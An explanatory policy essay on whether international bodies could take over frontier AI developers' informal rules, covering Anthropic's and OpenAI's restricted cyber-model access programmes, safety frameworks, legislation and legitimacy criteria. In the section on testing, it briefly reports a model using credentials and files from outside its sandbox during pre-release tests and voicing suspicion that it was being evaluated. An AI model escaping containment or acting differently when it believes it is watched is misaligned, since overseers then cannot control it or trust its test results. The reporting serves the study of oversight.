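# Can multilateral bodies replace the informal standards of a leading AI developer?

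## What would it mean to replace a leading developer's informal standards?

A small number of companies, the best known being Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. All three are American. These companies also set rules on who may use their models and for what, which dangers to test for before release, and how much to publish about the results. No treaty authorizes them to set these rules, and national law covers only part of what the rules address. Other developers nonetheless copy many of them, and banks, hospitals and governments that want the models have to accept them. In the autumn of 2026, several governments called for an international institution to take over some of this work, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Whether that could succeed depends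 first on which parts of the work the institution would take over.

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to a select group of organisations that included the US bank JPMorgan. Other banks wanted it too, so that they could repair their own weaknesses before an attacker found them. Three months later Seers reported for Reuters, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, that only a very small number of banks in Britain had the model, mainly the UK operations of US lenders. The large British banks had no date for getting it. Banks in the euro area had no access at all in May, Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank said in *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026). He urged them to search for flaws with the tools they had. Germany's central bank wanted Europe to request access officially, according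 to The Star's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026).

Anthropic and the US government together decided who could use Mythos. The government had restricted access, and Anthropic said it was coordinating each expansion with Washington. The United States is Anthropic's home state, meaning the state whose law directly governs it. Neither the supervisor of a bank in London nor any international body took part in deciding whether that bank could use the model. Access has since widened. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Data Ingenious, a software company in Jaipur, announced in November that it had the newest version. Data Ingenious got access through Anthropic's own application procedure.

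### Standards and the bodies that make them

| Term | Meaning | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| Informal standard | A rule that others follow although no law, treaty or recognised standards body adopted it | The 90 days that Google's security researchers, and a number of other teams, give a software maker to fix a flaw before they publish it |
| Formal standard | A rule that a recognised body adopted through its published procedure, whether or not the law requires it | ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security |
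| Access rule | A developer's rule on who may use a model, for what purpose, and when the developer withdraws access | A chatbot's minimum age for users |
| Evaluation norm | A shared practice on what a model's testers look for, who they are, when they test and what they report | Letting outside experts test a model before its release |
| Multilateral body | An organisation whose members are states and which acts under rules common to them | The World Health Organization |
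| Multistakeholder body | An organisation in which companies, experts, civil society and governments share decisions | ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names |
| Self-regulatory organisation | A body that an industry runs to set and enforce rules for its own members | FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers in the United States |

Whether a standard is formal or informal depends on who adopted it and how, not on how strictly people follow it. The ECB's supervisory guides have no legal force, but banks complained that in practice the guides seemed to shape supervisors' decisions as if they were binding. The literature review *International AI Institutions* makes a similar point about soft law, or norms without binding force: they are less precise and harder to enforce than legislation, but can still be influential.

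Anthropic's access rule for Mythos shows how detailed a private rule can be. The October 2026 version of the company's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access is for security teams and individual researchers. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission, and it covers up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access, for up to 25 users, allows tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfer systems. The program developed alongside Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first scheme for sharing Mythos with selected defenders, and OpenAI runs a comparable scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. An access rule like this begins as one company's policy and becomes an informal standard only when others start to follow it. The same is true of a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy linking a model's capabilities to required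 tests and safeguards.

Evaluation norms are looser. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had been testing Anthropic's models before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that in September 2026 the company launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access, for the first time. Two months later, the institute tested Mythos 5.2 before release, as did two other outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The practice was settled enough that its omission alarmed British officials, but it still depended on the company's consent.

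*International AI Institutions* counts as multilateral both organisations that states founded through a constituent document, such as the World Health Organization, and loose coalitions such as the G7. Its definition excludes the International Organization for Standardization, a recognised standards body that co-publishes ISO/IEC 27001, because its members are national standards institutes, some of them private, rather than states.

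### What "dominant" means

A developer is dominant when it can set terms that others must accept. This falls short of monopoly, since rivals exist and customers can sometimes leave. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Faces More Scrutiny Ahead Of IPO* summarises a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, one of the world's largest banks, adapted its practice to the wording of Anthropic's usage terms in June 2026 by removing Claude from the approved tools of its Hong Kong staff.

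Customers can push back, though. Also in June, Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and responses from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days to detect attacks. (Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos, with stronger safeguards and open to everyone.) The company admitted that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI offered eligible customers zero retention. By November, as Metz recounts in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic had worked with more than 100 customers on a compromise that kept the 30 days but let businesses hold the data in their own cloud storage. Anthropic gave way on the part that customers minded most, which suggests that a strong rival with a similar product limits how far a dominant developer can impose its rules.

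Anthropic, the company behind these terms, has a large business. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 are all customers. OpenAI competes for the same institutions and governments. Payment Expert (2026) reported that after the restrictions on Mythos, OpenAI wrote to the European Commission and member states to promise support. Google has its own Gemini models but also gives approved customers access to Mythos, a competitor's model, through its cloud.

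Switching between suppliers costs money, which strengthens all three. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI changing the interface to an older model, GPT-3.5, which left hundreds of dependent applications with costly migrations. The same essay cites research by MIT and Georgia Tech which found that closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, took about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Those figures date from January 2026 at the latest and aren't broken down by company, so they show the strength of closed models as a group but not of Anthropic in particular.

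Chinese open-weight models are the main limit on a leading developer's control. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and run it on their own machines, so its developer cannot later withdraw access. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Qwen keep improving on benchmarks and often beat larger closed models. Harriet Rees, a bank executive appointed by the British finance ministry to advise on AI, recommended building relationships with developers in China and France. But switching is harder for banks than it looks. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported in October that US regulators had begun asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed AI, and a model that is good in general may still be worse at the one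 task for which a bank wanted Mythos. Elderson also expected capabilities like Mythos's to spread soon, and once they do, an access rule on a single model controls much less.

### Five tasks that could move separately

Maintaining a rule like the Cyber Verification Program involves at least five tasks: writing it, testing against it, certifying compliance, enforcing it and revising it. These tasks require different skills and powers.

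Writing the standards is the easiest part to imagine another body doing. Anthropic's staff drew up the tiers and a list of activities that the company forbids in all of them, such as extortion and election interference. A committee of experts in Geneva could produce a similar document, given enough technical advice.

Testing is harder to transfer to an outside body because the tester needs access to the model. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. An outside body could repeat these tests only with Anthropic's help. It would also need people able to interpret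 the results, because Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice a suspicion that it was being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Certifying means declaring, in a form others can rely on, that a model or an applicant meets the rule. Outsiders already do some of this for Anthropic, whose private access rules rest in part on formal standards that other bodies wrote. A company applying for Red Team Access for its own testers can use an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as part of its evidence, and a specialist testing firm can use accreditation from a scheme such as CREST. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access.

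Anthropic's advantage is greatest in enforcement, because it controls the service. If a customer in the upper two tiers adds more users than its tier allows, the software cuts off the special access for all of that customer's workspaces until the number is back within the limit. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" when it sees activity that violates its policies. An international body cannot restrict access itself, so it would have to get the company to act or get a state to compel it.

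Revision matters because the models change quickly. Anthropic opened Mythos to a small group in April 2026, extended it to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, replaced a single level of verified access with three tiers in October, and set stricter login requirements for December. Any body that took over this rule would have to revise it within weeks or months.

Some current proposals already separate setting standards from verifying and enforcing them. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly in September that the International Telecommunication Union could supply technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency could be a model for verification. Biometric Update adds that a standards body can specify how to authenticate an AI agent and what records it must leave, while governments have to decide who must comply and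 what happens to those who don't.

### Three routes of replacement

Codification means writing the content of an informal standard into law or a formal standard. A parliament could codify Anthropic's three tiers by copying them into a statute, and a standards committee could do so by publishing them as a specification. The company may continue to do everything else, including the tests. It may also change its own practice the following month, leaving the codified text out of date.

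In a transfer, the holder of a standard hands it over to another body, which then maintains it. Anthropic would give up the right to amend the tiers and would apply whatever version the new body issued. A transfer requires the company's agreement and a receiving body with staff who can maintain the standard.

Displacement occurs when an outside body overrides the holder's rule with its own, and it needs no agreement. The clearest case so far came on 12 June 2026, when the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it. The company's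 home state acted alone, without any multilateral body, and displaced only the decision about who could have access. Anthropic still had to carry out that decision, and because it could not check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

Most realistic arrangements would be partial in the same way. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, and months of negotiation over the type and scope of access followed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported on 10 September that the agency was testing Mythos 5 but would not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nine days earlier. A public body had taken on some of the testing, but the company still chose the model and the terms. Anyone who says that an institution has replaced a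 company's standard should therefore be able to name the tasks it has taken over.

### Legitimacy and durability

Legitimacy, the right to set rules for others, is one of two tests that apply to every arrangement, private or international. Evidence that the people affected believe a rule-maker has this right does not establish that it does. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about where the right comes from, but the practical questions are fairly stable: who authorised the rule-maker, what say the people affected have, and whether they can challenge a decision. Belief is also hard to infer from behaviour. A bank that fills in Anthropic's application form may think the company is entitled to judge it, or may need the model and have nowhere else to go.

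A standard is durable if people still follow it, and somebody still acts when they break it, after incentives, leaders or governments change. The survival of the text is poor evidence of durability, because a treaty can remain formally in effect long after its parties have stopped applying it, and a rule that is amended every few months may be durable if people follow each new version. A company's standard is tested when a rival offers looser terms, when the executives who wrote it leave, or when the company's home state changes its policy. An international body faces similar shocks, such as a large member withdrawing or no longer paying its contributions.

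## How does one company's rule become a standard that others follow?

Anthropic's access tiers bind only the customers who sign up for them, but rival developers, cloud companies and governments can copy a company's rule or adjust their own practice to it. This has happened in two areas. Anthropic and OpenAI arrived at similar rules for restricting access to cyber models within about eight months, and it is hard to say who copied whom. In safety testing, Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that others took up. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had a policy of this type, and California law now requires one.

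### Two programmes for restricted cyber models

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber with the model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI explained that someone who wants to repair code and someone who wants to break into it can ask for its vulnerabilities in identical words. The company therefore decided to check the person as well as the request.

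Anthropic chose the participants in Glasswing, apart from open-source maintainers, who could apply through a separate scheme. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and extends access to the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. For the June expansion, Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could be the source of a catastrophe if attackers got into it. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not be selected because, as Mosk (2026) points out in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Anthropic's regional and ownership restrictions had already shut them out of all its models.

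A week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI took the opposite position. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it promised clear, objective criteria and automated checks. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) also contrasts a small, closed group of users with a trust-based scheme that tries to widen access while keeping safeguards. OpenAI's scheme, now called Daybreak, grew quickly. By September about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026).

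Daybreak has two tiers. Blue is open to individuals and organisations, and covers work such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Red is open only to organisations, and covers authorised attacks on systems and the specialised cyber models. The newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval. The criteria for access are less objective than the April announcement suggested, because OpenAI now also considers how far an applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It warns that no contract or purchase guarantees access.

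Anthropic already took applications from security professionals who wanted fewer restrictions on its Opus and Sonnet models. In October it extended that programme to Mythos and moved the Glasswing members into the top tier. Anthropic says it may reject applicants whose main business is not defensive or whose identity it cannot confirm. It also considers the applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to share access, and is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI, by contrast, has a separate track for governments, under terms that forbid offensive operations.

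Identity checks are nearly the same in the two programmes. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical passport, driving licence or identity card and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside verification company, collects and holds the images. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI runs a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, the procedure banks use to identify clients. Individual members must also log in with a physical security key. OpenAI appears to use Persona as well. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, is a security researcher's complaint that OpenAI kept refusing the application even though Persona's check succeeded. Anthropic had verified the same researcher instantly.

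Both companies monitor approved users with automated classifiers that scan for signs of an attack. Neither could probably investigate a flag without some record of the conversation, so Anthropic requires data retention by default from everyone in the programme, with an exemption for some customers. Its staff review the flags. OpenAI warned in April that customers who want it to keep no data might face limits on its more permissive models. It also makes customers do part of the monitoring, because its contract terms require them to report any suspected misuse of their credentials immediately. Customers must also cover third parties' claims arising from a breach, without the usual cap on liability.

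OpenAI, like Anthropic, reserves the right to revoke access at its sole discretion. It can suspend a customer without a refund or require more documents for continued access. An individual who switches off the required account security can also lose approval. OpenAI admits that it removed some Blue users' access because of a fault in its own verification process. Those users had to apply again, with no guarantee of regaining access.

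No one outside OpenAI and Anthropic hears appeals against their decisions. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or tell the applicant what the checks found. In the July 2026 version of its rules, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic provided an appeal form and conceded that it would sometimes decline eligible applicants by mistake. The October version has no section on appeals and says only that rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. A user whose whole account Anthropic has banned can still appeal, but to the company's own Safeguards team. Biometric Update concludes that controls of this kind lack independent oversight and that each provider decides for itself whom to trust.

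Anthropic could have copied the idea of a verification programme from OpenAI, whose programme had been running for two months when Anthropic promised its own in a footnote to the Glasswing announcement. But both companies faced the same problem at almost the same time, and banks in a similar position have long checked identity documents, so independent development could explain most of the resemblance. The later changes look more like mutual adjustment. Anthropic let security teams apply for Mythos, which it had first reserved for a closed list, while OpenAI required an additional approval for its strongest cyber model. By then, each company could read the other's published terms. Anthropic has also applied the same method to biologists, through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

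### Safety frameworks, from one company to the statute book

METR, the outside evaluator that also tested Mythos 5.2, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and a company first put it into practice that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from the same month, so Anthropic, the leading developer, was the first to adopt the idea but did not invent it alone. The policy's first version also borrowed its structure, sorting AI systems into safety levels modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

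The original policy was a series of if-then promises. Anthropic named dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, and tested its models for them. If a model reached one of these thresholds, the company had to have stronger safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. If it could not provide them, it had to hold the model back. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

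OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework later in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Both kept the conditional structure but changed the labels and some of the contents. In the versions METR compared, Anthropic uses Capability Thresholds, OpenAI uses High and Critical levels, and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI requires safeguards at the Critical level while a model is in development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) to the list of dangers.

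Some of the wording is similar. Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons covers help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's High threshold covers help to anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". One company may have copied the other, or both may have consulted the same few experts on biological weapons. The shared structure is stronger evidence of a common source, because a safety policy doesn't have to include capability thresholds. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA all wrote policies without them. Nine other companies included them, which suggests that they were working from each other's documents or from METR's.

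#### Seoul, May 2024

At a summit that Britain co-chaired in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The commitments drew inspiration from frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy.

The signatories of the Seoul text promised to assess the risks of their models, to set thresholds, to explain what they would do if a model reached one, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. These promises keep the main elements of the company policies, including the last and most demanding one. But the drafters changed the definition of a threshold. In Anthropic's policy, it is a capability that a tester can look for in the model. In the Seoul text, it is the point at which a severe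 risk becomes "intolerable", and to find that point a company also has to estimate who might misuse the model and how well everyone else could defend themselves. The drafters also left out specific capability levels and let each company set its own.

Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published the framework they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having published nothing, IBM as having only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung as having a framework that covered AI that runs on its devices. The other twelve had policies by then, and more than half of those date from 2025, according to the November update of the *International AI Safety Report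 2025*. A public promise to governments seems to have led some companies to write policies when Anthropic's example alone had not, though some of them might have written one anyway.

METR checked the twelve policies for nine elements in December 2025:

| Element | Policies that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Accountability (internal or external oversight) | 12 | None |
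| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

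Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's G42. The others most often leave out elements that could block a release or make a model look more dangerous. This count favors the weaker policies, since a vague sentence about oversight scores the same as a detailed procedure. It does show that some companies copied only part of the framework.

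#### Brussels, Sacramento and Albany

The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code returns to the older type of threshold, requiring signatories to define tiers of risk by what a model can do, although they may add other measures, such as the model's tendency to behave in a certain way. It is stricter than the Seoul text in requiring that the tiers be measurable and that at least one lie beyond what the model has reached so far.

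California's Senate Bill 53, also from 2025, made a voluntary practice compulsory. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. But developers still choose the thresholds, which "may include" several tiers, and the law did not make the Seoul promise not to release a model whose risks are too high a general rule. A developer that wrote such a promise into its own framework has to keep it only as long as it stays there, and companies revise these documents often (Anthropic's has reached version 3.4).

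New York followed with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois has since enacted its own law.

The EU and California both went back to basing thresholds on capabilities, which suggests that their drafters worked more from the companies' frameworks than from the Seoul commitments. Both ask developers to state a threshold, but still largely let them decide the level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without more protection.

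### Why others adopt the rule

The simplest reason others follow a company's rule is that it is already written down. A government preparing a summit in a few months needs a text to start from, and in early 2024 the available texts came from three companies. Whoever publishes first also chooses the vocabulary and the list of dangers. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are still the most common dangers in the twelve policies. Anthropic has deliberately used early publication with the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to other software, and again with Glasswing, where it invited the rest of the industry to help set standards. In the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic also said that an independent third-party body might be the ideal place for this work in the medium term.

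Customers, by contrast, follow access rules because they need the model. Mosk's study suggests what they would lose without it. He used the public record of software flaws to compare the large US firms that had early access to Mythos with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had none. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. Anthropic did not choose these firms at random, and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Still, few security chiefs would turn down such an advantage because they disliked the data retention clause.

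Independent researchers, who search companies' software for flaws and are paid for each valid report, had no access either. Those who had worked only on the favoured firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. Anthropic's access rule changed whose code they searched, even though they had not signed anything with the company.

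Cloud companies also depend on Anthropic, because they resell its models. Anthropic's programme requires human review of safety flags by default, and Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support that, so most Bedrock customers cannot join until the two companies find a solution. On Google's Agent Platform, a customer must accept a safety addendum and switch on data sharing with Anthropic for each model it uses. The cloud companies are adapting their services to Anthropic's rule, although they are far larger than most of its customers.

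Governments are customers as well. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that its cyber models are used by NATO's communications agency, ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. These bodies might be expected to help write an international access rule, but they currently need a company's approval to get access themselves. They have two suppliers to choose from, but a second supplier reduces their dependence on the first only if its models are nearly as good. On one test of developing working attacks, which Mosk cites, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, while the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the time scored 38.1 and 40.7.

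People who work with several companies carry norms between them. METR has tested models for more than one developer, publishes example frameworks that companies can adapt, and offers to advise laboratories that are considering one. An evaluator has good reason to want developers' frameworks to be similar, since it can then compare results. People also move between developers, evaluators and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the research group from which METR grew, and in 2024 became head of safety at the US government's AI institute. It is much harder to show that a particular person brought a clause from one organization to another, so this part of the explanation is based more on plausibility than on documents.

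Legislators borrow from companies and from each other. A bill that requires what the largest developers already do is easier to pass, because those developers can hardly call it impossible. When a second state follows the first, companies are spared a conflicting set of duties. The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws now act together. In September 2026, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they called on the laboratories to negotiate a common framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify. They appealed to the laboratories because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but insisted that the framework should not replace legislation. If the companies do write one, the same legislators will have a text they can write into law.

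### Two regulators and two standards

A simple game helps explain why New York decided to move towards California's text. Suppose two regulators must each choose a testing standard for frontier models, either the leading developer's (A) or an alternative (B). The home regulator, in the leader's country, prefers A because local companies already comply with it. The foreign regulator prefers B because it suits its own industry and law. But both care most about choosing the same standard, because otherwise developers face two incompatible sets of tests and neither regulator can rely on the other's results. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the home regulator's listed first in each cell.

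| | Foreign regulator chooses A | Foreign regulator chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Home regulator chooses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Home regulator chooses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both regulators use A, neither has a reason to switch to B alone, because the foreign regulator's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 and the home regulator's from 3 to 0. This makes both choosing A a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Both choosing B is also an equilibrium, by the same reasoning. A persists because it was adopted first, and nothing in the payoffs makes it the better standard.

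The foreign regulator would gain by switching to B if it were confident enough that the home regulator would switch too. Let *p* be the probability a regulator assigns to the other one switching. For the foreign regulator, B is worth 3*p* on average and A is worth 2(1 − *p*), so it should switch only if *p* is above 2/5. For the home regulator, B is worth 2*p* and A is worth 3(1 − *p*), so it should switch only if *p* is above 3/5. While everybody uses A and nobody has announced a change, both probabilities are close to zero.

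The game also shows why a regulator might welcome a standard it does not much like. Without an earlier text to guide them, the two regulators could end up guessing. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, the home regulator picks A 60% of the time and the foreign regulator picks it 40% of the time. Their choices then differ 52% of the time, and each regulator's expected payoff is only 1.2. The foreign regulator would get 2 if both were certain to choose A.

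How firmly standard A holds depends on the payoff for going it alone, which is set at zero here. If that payoff were 1, the foreign regulator would still stay with A, but if it were more than 2, the regulator would leave without waiting for anyone else. The European Union is closer to leaving than most, since developers want access to its market enough to satisfy a separate code. A small country that asked for its own tests might not get the model.

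An international body could make each regulator's choice depend on the other's. Under a treaty that takes effect only when both have ratified it, neither can end up alone on B, so the outcomes worth nothing disappear. The regulators then compare A for both with B for both. With these numbers, moving from A to B gives the foreign regulator 1 more and the home regulator 1 less. The home regulator would therefore refuse, and the foreign regulator would have to give up its entire gain to compensate it fully. A body that can only coordinate will not get them from A to B. To move them off A, it would need either the power to overrule the home regulator or a third standard that both prefer to A, such as one worth 3.5 to each.

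## Does a company or an international body have the better claim to set the rules?

A standard can persist because it came first, even if the company that wrote it had no right to set it. Political theorists have developed criteria for judging that right, mostly for governments and international organisations. By those criteria, a leading developer's claim is provisional. It is fairly good while nobody else can write the standards, but weaker where customers have no other supplier or outsiders cannot see the evidence. A body that gave every state one vote would have a broader mandate, though some of the governments voting in it would have a poor claim to represent their own citizens.

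### The criteria

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy in *Governing in Europe* (1999). A decision has input legitimacy if it reflects what the people bound by it want, usually because they elected whoever made it. It has output legitimacy if it solves a shared problem that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation could not. Vivien Schmidt, who also studies the European Union, later added "throughput", the quality of the process in between, which depends on whether decision-makers are competent, open, accountable and willing to consult. In her view, a good process cannot make up for bad results or for people's lack of a say, but a corrupt or closed process can discredit an otherwise sound decision.

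*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) offers the most detailed test of whether an international organisation has a right to rule. If it has that right, the people under it have a reason to follow a rule even when they don't think that particular rule is a good one, much as a club member has a reason to follow rules she agreed to when she joined. The test is deliberately less demanding than justice, because people disagree about what justice requires, and no institution would get enough support to function if everyone held out for a fully just one.

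Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose three substantive criteria for judging whether a global governance institution is legitimate. Minimal moral acceptability means the institution does not persistently violate the least controversial human rights, such as the right to physical security. Comparative benefit means it provides something people could not otherwise get, and its claim to legitimacy is weaker if a feasible alternative would do much better without an excessively difficult transition. Integrity means its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and goals. An institution that does badly on one of these criteria can still be legitimate if the alternatives are worse.

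An institution must also be accountable, which requires standards, information about whether the institution meets them, and someone able to penalize it if it does not. Buchanan and Keohane add that outsiders must be able to dispute the terms of accountability, including who holds the institution to account. They also presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it.

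Buchanan and Keohane wrote their criteria for global governance institutions, but most of the criteria also apply to a developer that makes rules for others and cuts off those who break them, because its role is similar enough.

| Criterion | A company's access rule | A body in which each state has one vote |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Large customers can bargain; people who are not customers have no say | Every government has a say, but many do not answer to their citizens |
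| Throughput | Published terms, private decisions, appeals only to the company | A formal procedure, with much left to officials |
| Output | Fast and expert, but limited to the company's own models | Slow, but able to cover every developer if members enforce the rule |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Varies with the company and its rule | Varies with the members, some of which abuse rights at home |
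| Comparative benefit | High while no other body can do the work | Unproven for frontier models |
| Integrity | The company can rewrite a promise before it would have to break it | Members can block the action that the body exists to take |
| Accountability | To owners, large customers and the home state | To member governments, often mainly the richest |

A company can meet the integrity criterion too easily, by changing its stated policy. After Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to hold back an inadequately protected model, it could release such a model without contradicting its own policy. A treaty organisation usually needs many governments to agree before it can change its stated goals, so any gap between its goals and its conduct stays visible for longer.

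### The company's case

A developer knows its model better than anyone else. Its staff trained the model, watched it fail and tested it before any outsider could. It can also act quickly, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its access rule for Mythos twice in the six months after the model's release. The large developers have also built more safety infrastructure than any law required, as even their critics concede.

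These advantages matter most under comparative benefit, which compares an institution with its feasible alternatives. No international body can yet do the testing or enforcement on its own. If Anthropic gave up its access rule, there would probably be either no rule or an order from the US government. A bank that thinks Anthropic has no right to vet banks might therefore still have good reason to respect the rule for now. That reason would lapse once a competent public body existed.

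Technical knowledge also does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic can estimate how often Mythos will escape from a sandbox, but it has no special insight into how much of that risk the patients of a British hospital ought to bear. A committee of British MPs made this distinction in a 2026 report on AI safety, summarised in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The MPs found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. They recommended that ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide what risks society accepts, that the AI Security Institute supply the technical evidence, and that a separate regulator enforce the ministers' decisions.

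A simpler argument for the company is ownership. Anthropic built Mythos with its own money, and a manufacturer may normally choose its customers. This is a good reply to anyone who claims a right to buy the model, but a weaker one to people who never wanted to buy it and are still affected by it, such as the depositors of a bank that attackers broke into because it could not find its own flaws in time. The law also routinely limits ownership when a product can injure people. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a recall of AI-enabled medical devices even though their makers own them.

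### When does a customer's consent count?

Anthropic's customers, unlike a bank's depositors, have signed a contract with the company. If a bank's lawyers read Anthropic's terms and accept them, it seems odd to say that Anthropic is imposing rules on the bank.

Buchanan and Keohane consider a similar argument about states. Every member of the World Trade Organization, including small democracies, agreed to join. But a small country that stays out suffers serious losses, so they call its membership "hardly voluntary". They argue that consent can give a right to rule only if it is substantially voluntary, and conclude that even the consent of democracies is not enough by itself.

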